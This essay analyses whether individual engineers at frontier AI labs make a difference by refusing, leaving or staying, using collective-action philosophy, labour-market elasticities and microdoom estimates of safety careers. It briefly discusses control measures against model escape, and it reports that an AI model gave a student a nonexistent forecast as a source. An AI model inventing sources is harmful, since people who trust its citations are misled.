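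She could reply that the test is about a lack of acts, and that machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release its pint as a person would be. Her reply would imply that the person holding the last pint has no reason to pour it, even if everyone else on Earth will die unless enough water arrives. That is hard to believe, because the pint adds the same amount to the cart, at the same odds, as it did when the others were people.

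In another version, the other pint-holders don't intend to give, but the floor is so slippery that many will probably fall and spill their water into the cart. Spilling water by accident is still an act of adding it, so by Nefsky's test the last pint-holder has as much reason to pour as in the original case. Fanciullo thinks the reason is weaker. He tentatively suggests that it depends on what the others intend, and that there is more reason to contribute alongside people who would contribute if enough others did.

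The suggestion fits the lab well. A refusal is like a pint added to the single machine's if one executive will decide alone whether to cancel the run and ignores the staff. There is much more reason to refuse if a hundred colleagues would each do so provided enough others did, even though none of them has refused yet.

### One step closer

Gunnemyr thinks people see no reason to act in these cases because they assume that a cause must make a difference to whether its effect occurs. He argues that a single drive can be one of the many causes of climate change even if the climate would have changed without it. *Reasons for action* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2022) turns this view of causes into an account of reasons.

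In one of their examples, two engineers at a nuclear plant notice a problem, and each presses a button that is enough on its own to shut the reactor down. Neither press makes a difference to whether it shuts down. But if one engineer had held back, only the other's press would have prevented a disaster, so each press made the shutdown more *secure*. Roughly, an outcome that happens is more secure the more would have to change for it not to happen, and an outcome that doesn't happen is more secure the closer it is to happening. A person has a reason to do one thing rather than another if it makes a better outcome more secure and a worse one less secure.

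This gives a definite answer in Drops of Water, even though there is no sharp line between suffering and relief. Suppose 6,000 other people each pour a pint, and relief takes 9,000 pints. For the men to get relief, 3,000 people would have to act differently without one more pint, but only 2,999 with it. The extra pint would also bring relief one step closer if it took 8,500 pints or 9,500, so nobody needs to know exactly where relief begins.

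Gunnemyr and Touborg support their account with the principle that if a group ends up with a bad outcome it could have avoided, at least one member must have failed to do something they had reason to do. Suppose three people paint their boats with a cheap, toxic paint, and the lake's ecosystem collapses. Two boats with this paint would have been enough to cause the collapse, so none of the three could have prevented it alone. But if none of them had a reason to use a safer paint, then no one failed to do something they had reason to do, which the principle rules out. Since all three are in the same position, Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that each had a reason to use the safer paint.

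Gunnemyr and Touborg's account sometimes gives a different answer from Nefsky's. In one example, two contestants on opposite sides of a wall win a million dollars each if both raise a hand or neither does, and both raise a hand. Nefsky's test implies that each also had a reason to keep it down, since that could have helped if the other had done the same. Gunnemyr and Touborg avoid this implication by considering what the other contestant actually did. So if the engineers could stop the run either by all refusing to start it or by all objecting at a later review, but not by a mixture of the two, each should do whichever the others have chosen.

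In the original case, the engineer's refusal would cut the number of further refusals needed from 101 to 100. That is a reason to refuse even if no colleagues will follow, provided they are free to. But going from 101 to 100 reduces the number by one, just as going from one to zero does, and only the second reduction stops the run. Gunnemyr and Touborg leave open how strong such reasons are, so their account can show that the engineer has some reason to refuse, but not that refusing is worth losing a salary.

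Many people will still feel that one nuclear engineer had no reason to press a button when the other was pressing hers. According to Gunnemyr and Touborg, these people are treating the other engineer's choice as fixed, so they compare fewer possibilities. Gunnemyr thinks it is often right to compare the wider range. That seems right for judging whether all 500 engineers behaved as they should, but someone deciding how much to give up has good reason to consider what the other 499 are likely to do.

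### Taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that anyone who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for the harm it causes, whatever difference their own part makes. His example, as Gunnemyr retells it, is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when eight thousand airmen flew in more than a thousand planes. The firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had refused to go, so each could truthfully tell the survivors that he had not made them worse off. Kutz thinks each was still accountable, because he intentionally took part in the bombing.

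A person can be accountable for a harm without being at fault. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket on a bed of flowers and ruins it. Kutz thinks the friend who fetched the drinks owes the gardener some response but did nothing wrong. Nefsky therefore asks how complicity could show that anyone ought to have acted differently. One reply is that the friend couldn't foresee the damage, whereas someone who can foresee that a group will do harm ought to stay out of it. Nefsky expects people to disagree about whether foreseeing the harm is reason enough to stay out when doing so wouldn't spare anyone from it.

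She also doubts that a superfluous act is a way of taking part. A torturer who turns a dial for fifty dollars, after making sure this makes no difference to the victim, may intend only to earn the money. Kutz sometimes allows that people can take part in a project by expressing membership or support. But then someone with a pint of water in Drops of Water could take part just as well by wearing a T-shirt supporting the project as by pouring in the pint.

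These objections are weaker against the engineer than against the torturer. A lab gives its engineers tasks that fit into a common plan, and someone who fixes a fault in the training code intends the run to succeed, even if only for the pay. The work also moves the run forward, whereas Small's pushing does nothing for the car. Under Kutz's principle, the engineer is therefore accountable for any harm the run does, even though the other 499 would have managed without them. The engineer has a reason to leave the project whether or not leaving makes anyone safer.

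Kutz's principle is less useful for the race between labs. Engineers at rival companies don't share a project, though their work may together push every company to take more risks. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) distinguishes harm that a group causes by acting together from harm that builds up from many people's uncoordinated acts. Harm from a lab's training run is the first kind, and harm from the race is closer to the second. The philosopher Brian Lawson would extend the principle to anyone who *knowingly* contributes to a shared harm. Gunnemyr objects that nobody can knowingly contribute without contributing, which brings back the question of how an act can contribute if it makes no difference.

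### Leaving it to institutions

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepts the conclusion these philosophers resist. Gunnemyr reports his argument that no individual has a climate-related reason to give up a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, and that dealing with climate change is governments' job. He recommends enjoying the drive while working for a law against it. By the same reasoning, the engineer may keep working on the run while pressing the company to cancel it or the government to ban it.

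Gunnemyr objects that campaigning faces the same problem as driving less. Sweden will most likely adopt the same climate policy whether or not he joins a protest, and even a much better Swedish policy would hardly affect the climate. If making no difference removes the reason to skip a drive, it should remove the reason to campaign too. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that campaigning has a better chance of making a difference than driving less, which may well be true. But the case for campaigning would then depend on comparing the chances, and some engineers might have a better chance of making a difference by refusing than by campaigning.

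He is right that acting together can be the only useful thing to do. In an example from the philosopher Virginia Held, a man is bleeding to death in a collapsed building. Three passers-by could save him by removing some beams, but lifting each beam takes all three of them, and they argue about which to move first until he dies. Each had a reason to agree on a plan, or simply to help with whichever beam someone else took hold of, but none had a reason to try lifting a beam alone. Refusing alone may be useless in the same way.

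Kahn thinks individuals have both kinds of duty. Their main duty is to organise, so that some effective authority prevents the harm in the long term. But if serious harm is close and organising would take too long, they also have a duty of restraint, a duty not to add to the harm when holding back could help prevent it. Kahn's argument is about uncoordinated harms, but it also applies to the training run. A law might take years and the run might finish in months, so the engineer should refuse as well as campaign if refusals could help stop the run.

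### Where the verdicts differ

Changing what the engineer knows separates these views.

| View | Nobody else is about to refuse | More than a hundred colleagues are undecided | An automated system will finish the run if the engineers don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of acts (Parfit) | Working is wrong | Working is wrong | Working is not wrong on this ground |
| Helping (Nefsky) | Weak reason to refuse | Stronger reason to refuse | No reason to refuse |
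| Security (Gunnemyr and Touborg) | Some reason to refuse | Some reason to refuse | No reason to refuse |
| Complicity (Kutz) | Reason to refuse | Reason to refuse | Reason to refuse |
| Institutions (Sinnott-Armstrong) | Campaign instead | Campaign instead | Campaign instead |

In the last column, the engineer is in a position like that of Williams's chemist George if another scientist were certain to do the same research. The only remaining reason to refuse is to avoid complicity, which may explain why a person would decline to build a weapon that a machine would build anyway. That reason has to rest on the engineer's own connection with the harm, because refusing would not prevent it.

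The views also disagree if the engineer could do more by staying. Suppose the engineer would persuade twenty colleagues to refuse as well by staying on the run for another month, but nobody by leaving now. Staying would then bring a halt twenty-one steps closer instead of one, so it is better on both the helping and security views. On the complicity view, the month's work counts against staying. If the run is dangerous, twenty more refusals seem to matter more than a month of work that others would have done anyway, though an engineer who expects to persuade twenty people should be able to name a few of them.

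## If one employee refuses or leaves, does someone else do the work?

Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, a chemist who badly needs work and is offered a job in weapons research. He has just finished his doctorate, and poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to go out to work while their children are small, which is hard on the whole family. The older chemist who can get him the job says that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses. He adds that the rival who would be hired instead has no scruples about chemical weapons and will probably push the research harder than George would.

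If that is right, George's refusal leads to more research on chemical weapons. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, should then tell him to take the job, and Williams complains that they would find this obvious. They would hold George responsible for his rival's research as well as his own. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, calls this doctrine negative responsibility. Williams thinks it leaves out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, which he connects with integrity.

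A utilitarian might try to justify George's refusal by counting further effects: the job might make him miserable, or his refusal might set an example. Williams doubts that either helps. If taking the job is best, then guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little. Hardly anyone will hear of George's choice, and those who do have probably made up their minds already, so his example would have little effect.

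Integrity needn't outweigh everything else. Williams also describes Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim kills one of them himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams accepts that someone might conclude that Jim should do it, but he doesn't accept that the answer is obvious. Similarly, a lab employee who could prevent a disaster by staying would need a very good reason to leave. But few employees know exactly what will follow from each choice, as Jim does. Even in George's case, we know what his rival will do only because Williams stipulates it. At a real lab, whether someone else will do the work is an empirical question, and usually someone else will do part of it.

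### The labour market's answer

Suppose 1,000 people in the industry do the same kind of capabilities work, and one of them leaves it for good. Employers are now a worker short, so they raise pay a little. Higher pay attracts people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, but some employers respond to it by hiring fewer people. When pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work rises by s%, where s is the elasticity of supply, and the number employers want falls by d%, where d is the elasticity of demand.

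The person who left was 0.1% of the workforce. Pay stops rising when newcomers and abandoned posts together make up for that 0.1%, so if pay rises by x%,

s × x + d × x = 0.1, which gives x = 0.1/(d + s).

Employment falls by d × x per cent. For a workforce of 1,000, that is

fall in employment = d/(d + s) of a worker.

The effect of one exit does not depend on the size of the workforce. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, one exit lowers employment by 0.67 of a worker, and newcomers replace the other 0.33. With s = 3, employment falls by only 0.25. These are averages, like the expected differences in earlier examples. George's case is the extreme in which s is so large that his refusal does not reduce employment at all.

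The effect of leaving also depends on demand. If employers will pay almost anything to fill a post, d is close to zero, and one exit has little effect even when workers are hard to find. With s still at 0.5 but d at 0.1, employment falls by only 0.17 of a worker, because employers raise pay until someone takes the job.

The formula describes the whole industry, and an individual lab can do better by hiring from its rivals. A lab that loses an engineer may soon replace them, leaving a competitor one short. People who leave a lab may also stay in the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Barret Zoph joined OpenAI in 2022, left in late 2024 for the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned in early 2026 and left again five months later. His moves changed which company he worked for more than they changed the industry's total labour.

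If an employee refuses a task but stays at the lab, the manager can give it to a colleague who already knows the code, so replacement is quick and nearly complete. But the employee who refused still fills a post. If the lab has a fixed number of posts and gives that employee harmless work, it has one fewer person for the work they object to.

### When the replacement is worse, or less careful

Counting workers treats the newcomer as a copy of the person who left. To see what happens otherwise, take an engineer whose capabilities work adds 10 units of risk a year, but who removes 4 by catching faults and objecting to shortcuts. Her replacement would be 90% as productive and so add 9 units, but would remove only 1. The figures are invented. Let r be the share of her job that newcomers refill, which is s/(d + s). If she leaves, yearly risk changes by

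r × (9 − 1) − (10 − 4) = 8r − 6.

| Supply elasticity, with d = 1 | Share of the job refilled | Change in yearly risk if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | falls by 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | none |
| so large that someone always takes over | 1 | rises by 2 |

The engineer and her replacement are the same people in every row. Whether she should leave depends on how easily the lab can hire.

The result also depends on how careful she really is. If she removes 2 units of risk rather than 4, the change becomes 8r − 8, and leaving never makes things worse. Most people who stay at a lab to be a good influence have only their own judgment as evidence of that influence, so they should try the calculation with a lower figure than their first guess. Leaving also looks better if the replacement is much less skilled. If the replacement were only half as productive and added 5 units, the change would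 be 4r − 6, so her exit would lower the risk even if someone always took over.

### How scarce are frontier researchers?

In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for over a decade cites one technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. The number had grown, but very few people could improve on the most advanced models, and standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. Many of these jobs require doctoral-level knowledge, which takes years to acquire, so labs can't quickly train more candidates.

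One unnamed person's guess is weak evidence, and labs have been hiring for nearly two years since. The pay is better evidence, but it bears on both elasticities. Labs pay $5 million because few people can do the work, which suggests a low s, and because they would rather pay that much than leave the post empty, which suggests a low d. A low d would make sense, since training a leading model costs so much that a researcher who improves the result by a few per cent is worth the pay. If s and d are both 0.2, one person's exit shrinks the workforce by half a worker. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.05, it shrinks by a fifth of a worker. So scarcity makes it more likely that whoever fills the post will be less good at the job, but it doesn't show that labs will leave posts empty.

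Most lab employees are not among the hundred. The Brookings commentary says that thousands of people could do most jobs at ordinary technology companies. The same must be true of many jobs in sales, product design and routine engineering at a lab. The commentary accepts that others will replace people who resign, and adds that the replacements often have similar ideas. If so, the gap in caution between the engineer and her replacement may be smaller than in the example.

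When a safety employee leaves, a lab may not replace them. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. After both of its leaders left in May 2024, the company dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research, according to Fortune (2024). *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that when the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, moved to other work, a spokesperson said several teams now shared the job. The departures may not have caused these changes, since leaders may leave because their team is already losing support. Still, a lab earns its revenue from capable models, so it has a stronger incentive to replace the people who build them than to replace safety staff.

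### What automation does to one person's leverage

The labour market formula becomes misleading once AI agents can do much of the research. Employers can then easily manage with fewer people when pay rises, so d is high. With d = 10 and s = 0.5, one exit lowers human employment by 0.95 of a worker, yet the research hardly slows because the agents take over the work. The formula is still correct about the number of people employed, but that number no longer indicates how much research the lab does.

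Automation can also make a few people harder to replace. Someone who decides what a thousand agents should investigate, or who can tell whether their results are sound, becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a lab where only a handful of staff take the danger seriously. One reader replied that such a lab might use automation to run a secret project with a small trusted core. Losing any member of that core could set the project back significantly. But the company's leaders would presumably choose people unlikely to refuse, and employees outside the core might not know enough about the project to object.

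Most employees probably lose leverage as automation improves. Someone who is hard to replace today but expects AI agents to do the job in two years has a reason to use that leverage early, by refusing the work, bargaining for a safety measure or leaving.

### Staying to make the lab safer

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a detailed case for staying even at a reckless company. He imagines a lab that talks about AI risk in general but, apart from ten employees, doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it. Those ten can't slow the company down, but they can do things that are easier for the company to allow than to forbid, such as collecting evidence that the models are dangerous, adding measures that make it harder for a model to escape, or doing alignment research. Their work can use only a little of the company's computing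 power, perhaps 3%, and it must make almost no extra work for colleagues, who would otherwise get it removed.

Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk in this way, especially if outside researchers design measures they can use. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, although his advice depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this to Anthropic, where he expects many people will already be trying to introduce reasonable measures, so one more person would add much less.

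Rohin Shah objects that almost anything useful affects other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. He makes an exception for checking afterwards what AI models have done inside the company, which would inconvenience few people. He also expects that the ten researchers would get about 0.3% of the computing power, because managers would think their work less useful than other research. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise doubts that a company in a hurry would give 3% of its budget to a topic it didn't care about. Shah adds that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much.

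These objections narrow the case for staying but don't defeat it, since Shah agrees that people can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the computing power. They suggest that an employee who plans to stay should be able to name a specific measure they would introduce, rather than just "being a voice for caution", and explain why nobody would bother to stop it.

What insiders ask for matters a great deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's attempt, over several months, to stop Google from signing a military AI deal that wouldn't rule out killer robots or mass surveillance. Nearly everyone the employee asked for help declined, including senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety. The campaign asked the company to give up business and supporters to risk their standing, and Shlegeris's ten employees would avoid asking for either. Its failure is evidence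 that insiders struggle to change a company's direction, but it is weak evidence about whether they can get a company to monitor its models.

### Leaving, and pressing from outside

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that even safety staff do more harm than good by working at a frontier lab. In Ellen's view, looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. Managers can also move safety staff to product work they never signed up for, and long hours among equally well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep a clear view of the risks.

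Benjamin, replying for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, disagreed and said that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of the organisation's readers. Another reader told Ellen, much as the older chemist told George, that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it. The reader said the lab would then look only slightly less respectable, and its staff would gradually come to hold less cautious beliefs. They thought the argument probably justified taking capabilities jobs too.

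The argument that someone else will do the work is strongest for junior staff, whose names add nothing to a lab's reputation. It is weaker for a well-known researcher. The lab can hire someone else to write the code, but the replacement won't have the same record of warning about AI, so the lab loses some respectability.

Ellen replies that people shouldn't treat this purely as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at the labs, a whole community would see that it might need to restrict the labs' work. The labour market formula supports part of this. If potential replacements become less willing to take a leaver's job, s falls. Lowering s from 3 to 0.5, with d = 1, raises the effect of each exit from 0.25 to 0.67 of a worker. A campaigner who makes lab work less respectable therefore increases the effect of every later refusal, and may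 achieve more this way than by refusing a job. However, cautious people are the most likely to listen. A campaign that put off a hundred careful candidates and no careless ones would slightly reduce the labs' staff but make the labs much less careful.

Outside pressure on a lab may also depend on people who once worked there. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and publicly warned about its conduct. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, names him as one of the few clear examples of integrity in the field. One researcher replied that Kokotajlo would have shown more integrity if he had never joined, but that nobody would have noticed him. People who stay can also help those who leave. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, according to Fortune (2026).

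Neither side has measured how a lab changes when a careful person leaves. If a lab that has lost many such people is careless, their leaving may have caused the carelessness or resulted from it. Until someone can separate the two, the best guide is probably how quickly the lab would fill the person's job, with whom, and what it has let that person do in it.

### When safety work speeds up capabilities

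All of this assumes that safety work makes AI safer. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that some of the past decade's safety work mainly made AI more capable.

His chief example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that score well. Researchers such as Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw this as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. It also made products much better. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The comparison may overstate InstructGPT's advantage, since it was trained to give answers that people like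 those labellers would prefer, as Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo.

ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT and WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several researchers had joined the WebGPT project for safety reasons, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT's launch then drew many billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, Irving led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which later helped DeepMind develop Gemini. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, had expected RLHF to fail, but said afterwards that a real chatbot needed it.

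Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argues that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. Ngo finds the first claim hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT result. He objects to the second because safety researchers used similar arguments to defend speeding up almost every part of AI development, and if every part is sped up, nothing remains to slow progress later.

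*The AI people have been right a lot* defends the work differently, arguing that AI companies would probably have done it anyway because customers don't want a system they can't understand. If so, the work did less harm, but also less good. A safety researcher can't excuse RLHF's contribution to the AI race by saying the company would have developed it anyway, and then take full credit for the better-behaved chatbots.

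Replaceability can even determine whether a contribution helps or harms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a person in a safety job removes 4 units of risk but adds 6 by making the lab's models more useful, for a net increase of 2. A less careful person would remove only 1 and still add 6, for a net increase of 5. Taking the job lowers the risk by 3 if the less careful person would otherwise have had it, but raises it by 2 if the job would have stayed empty. So accepting the job is worse the harder it would be for the lab to hire someone else.

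The argument that someone else would do the work goes wrong when that person is reasoning in the same way. Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by saying that another group would otherwise do it. But the most likely other groups also included researchers motivated by safety, who were justifying their own work by what their rivals would do. Each may have been right about the others, like Parfit's two gunmen, either of whom could truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Together they could have held back, at least for a while. Before relying on this argument, a person should therefore ask who the replacement would be. The argument may be sound if the replacement doesn't care about the risk, but if it is a colleague with the same doubts, it would be better to talk to them.

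Ngo recommends making such decisions as if choosing for many people, and stating in advance what would change one's mind. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. Irving, who now works for a government institute, is similarly torn. He thinks the arguments for doing safety work at labs are correct in many cases, but found them uncomfortable to live with.

Holding back also has drawbacks. The researcher who replied to Ngo about Kokotajlo belongs to a group called ACS. In early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking. It published nothing about them and worked on theory instead. The group got almost no credit for holding back, and had trouble raising money and keeping staff. If people who show restraint regularly lose funding and colleagues because of it, they will have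 less say over what happens next, and people who don't show restraint will do more of the work.

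## How much risk does one more safety researcher remove?

The units of risk in the last few examples were invented, but some people have tried to estimate the real effect of one more career in AI safety. They often use the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. With eight billion people alive, removing one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The most cost-effective global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor would have to give them about $40 million to save as many.

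### A model with diminishing returns

One calculation from 2023 assumes that each person who joins the field helps less than the one before. If a field of some ideal size I would cut the risk by R, then a field of N people cuts it by R × ln(N)/ln(I), and the next person to join removes

R × ln((N + 1)/N) / ln(I).

The calculation took the field to have 350 people and the ideal size to be 100,000. It supposed that a field of that size could cut the risk by 20 percentage points, for example from 30% to 10%. One more career then removes

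0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.0000496,

or just under 50 microdooms (the published figure is 49).

The ideal size hardly matters, since the formula uses only its logarithm. The number of people already in the field matters much more, and it has risen a lot since 2023. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It listed AI safety organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each. One reader objected that this leaves out many academics who do safety research without calling it that. Another, who worked at a research centre listed as having 25 people, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

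The count also looks low for the frontier labs, as it gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a combined 105 safety and governance staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, though it is unclear which jobs she included. If we replace the 105 with 373 and assume the rest of the field grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical staff, the total for December 2026 is about 1,600.

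Even that is probably too low. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 alumni of one training organisation, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time safety roles. Zershaaneh Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, puts the number working on misalignment alone in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Three thousand seems a reasonable figure for late 2026, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

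| People already in the field | Microdooms removed by one more |
|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 calculation) | 50 |
| 1,100 (McAleese's count) | 16 |
| 2,000 | 9 |
| 3,000 (a few thousand) | 6 |

The logarithm is a convenient assumption that nobody derived from evidence. It implies that every doubling of the field removes another 1.2 percentage points of risk, whether the field grows from 2,000 people to 4,000 or from one person to two. It also implies that the first 350 people had already removed 10 of the possible 20 points, which is hard to believe. In a simpler model from the same calculation, growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points, with each newcomer removing an equal share of about 10 microdooms.

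### The typical entrant

These figures are for an average researcher, and most researchers may be well below average. Another of the 2023 models uses a Pareto distribution and assumes that 10% of the people in the field account for 90% of its effect. Economists often use this distribution for wealth, because a few people have a great deal and most have little. If 350 people together remove 10 percentage points of risk, the mean is 0.10/350, or about 286 microdooms.

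In a Pareto distribution, the top fraction q of people account for q^k of the total. For the top 10% to account for 90%, k has to be about 0.046. The least effective person then removes k times the mean, or 13.1 microdooms, and someone who is outdone by a fraction q of the field removes

13.1 × q^(−0.954).

The median person therefore removes about 25 microdooms, someone at the 90th percentile removes 118, and someone at the 99th removes about 1,060. The published figures for the median and 90th percentile are higher, at 31 and 269, but the pattern is the same. Only about 4% of people remove more risk than the mean.

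If newcomers to a field of 3,000 vary in the same way, the average newcomer removes 6 microdooms but the median newcomer removes only 0.5. In the 2023 calculation, one more professional removed at least one microdoom on every model. That no longer holds for the median newcomer, although removing half a microdoom still saves about 4,000 lives in expectation.

Someone who knows nothing about how they compare with others should use the mean, because it includes their small chance of being exceptional. But most people know something, for example that they have published research, or that they applied for several safety jobs and got none. According to 80,000 Hours, some of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a few have what the employer needs, and those few tend to receive several offers. Two training organisations estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will complete programmes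 in 2026, while experienced supervisors are scarce. A junior researcher who takes up a supervisor's time may add less than these models suggest, and someone able to supervise five juniors may add much more.

### Two recent estimates

In 2026, a first-year university student who was choosing a career published an estimate that was meant to be very sceptical. It used these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
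|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | attributed to a forecasting group |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of all safety research done | 5% of the risk | a range suggested in an online comment |
| Research by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years | estimates of the field's size |
| Research by the student before AI replaces researchers | 1.7 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work, reduced for inexperience |
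| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | the student's judgment |

Multiplying these gives

0.0075 × 0.05 × log₂(15,001.7/15,000) × 0.30 ≈ 0.00000002,

or 0.02 microdooms. The student counted future generations as well, for a total of about 90 billion people at stake, and valued the career at $13.6 million in donations to global health charities. (The inputs as stated account for only about half of that.) To do as much good by donating, the student would have had to give about $5 million a year.

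A member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group, then pointed out that the 0.75% wasn't theirs. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had also cited a nonexistent January 2026 forecast by the group. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. The post now has a correction, and the student endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

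Using 25% raises the result 33-fold, to about 0.6 microdooms. The forecaster had independently estimated a similar figure. So the mistake made safety work look less valuable, and the student's conclusion still holds. But an input could be wrong by a factor of 33 without making the answer look odd, which is a bad sign for the method.

Another estimate contains no mistake but still varies a thousandfold depending on its assumptions. In its pessimistic case, the whole field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point, and 10,000 researchers share the credit, or 0.01 microdooms each. In its central case, the field has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five percentage points, and 2,500 researchers share the credit, or 10 microdooms each.

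### Which inputs drive the answer?

A simplified version of the student's method makes the inputs easier to compare. If each doubling of the field removes a fraction x of the risk, one more average person removes about

1.44 × risk × x × (share nobody else would have done) / (people in the field),

where 1.44 is 1/ln(2). Suppose that the risk is 5%, the median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Qureshi cites. With x at 5%, a share of 30% and a field of 3,000, one more person removes 0.36 microdooms. The table changes one input at a time.

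| Input | Range | Microdooms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.38% to 25% | 0.03 to 1.8 |
| The person's rank in the field | median to top 1% | 0.03 to 1.3 |
| Share nobody else would have done | 10% to 100% | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| Fall in risk per doubling | 1% to 10% of the risk | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| People in the field | 6,000 to 1,600 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

People with strong forecasting records gave the lowest risk figure, in a 2022 tournament, and Samotsvety gave the highest. Headcount is the only input that anyone has tried to count directly, and it affects the result least. If every input is at its low end, one more person removes 0.00008 microdooms, which saves less than one life in expectation. The figure rises to 84 microdooms, about a million times as much, if every input is at its high end.

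Someone choosing between two safety jobs can avoid much of this uncertainty. The risk of catastrophe and the size of the field are the same whichever job they take, so neither affects the comparison. They still need to know how useful each job is, how good they would be at it, and who would do it otherwise, but they can learn something about all three by talking to the employers.

### Averages and margins

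Dividing the field's total effect by its headcount repeats the mistake of crediting each person with a share of the total. A 2022 estimate did this when it gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered, then divided by the number of researchers. A reader objected that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the last few hundred add less than their share. The author agreed and added a correction.

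One more researcher can remove much less risk than the average researcher does. In the logarithmic model with 3,000 people, the field removes about 14 percentage points of risk, or 46 microdooms per person, but one more person removes only 6 microdooms. The Pareto model and the estimate of one life saved every five minutes both use averages, so their figures are probably several times too high for someone deciding whether to join.

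Another reader replied that nobody knows how results depend on the number of researchers, and that returns might sometimes increase, since a whole organisation might solve a problem that a brilliant researcher could not solve alone. This is a fair point about particular teams. A nine-person group that lacks only a security engineer may gain more from adding one than it did from adding its ninth member. But the engineer would have to look at the group to learn this, because a formula for the whole field would not show it.

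### Guesses about the whole field

The more basic problem is that nobody has measured how much risk the field removes. The 20 points in the logarithmic model and the 5% per doubling in the student's model are both guesses, and each model's results are proportional to its guess.

The student responded by choosing modest inputs and checking whether the result was still large. This works only if the inputs are modest. A 5% fall per doubling would be too optimistic if today's research turns out to be useless for controlling much more capable systems, which the student acknowledged was possible.

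Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 against taking such estimates literally. The rougher an estimate is, the more weight people should give to what they would have expected without it. Suppose that someone's initial guess for a typical career is 0.01 microdooms, give or take a factor of 10, and a model then gives 6, give or take a factor of 100. If both errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model gets a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate is

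0.01^0.8 × 6^0.2 ≈ 0.04 microdooms.

The example shows why a rough calculation with a spectacular result should change someone's mind by much less than the result suggests. 0.04 isn't the true answer either, because the initial guess is no better supported than the model's inputs.

### Contributions that do harm

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that safety work reduces risk. Some of it may have sped up AI development. A researcher who exaggerates a result may also convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, and poor work may distract people from better work. 80,000 Hours mentions critics who think the field has made political cooperation harder by associating AI safety with liberal politics.

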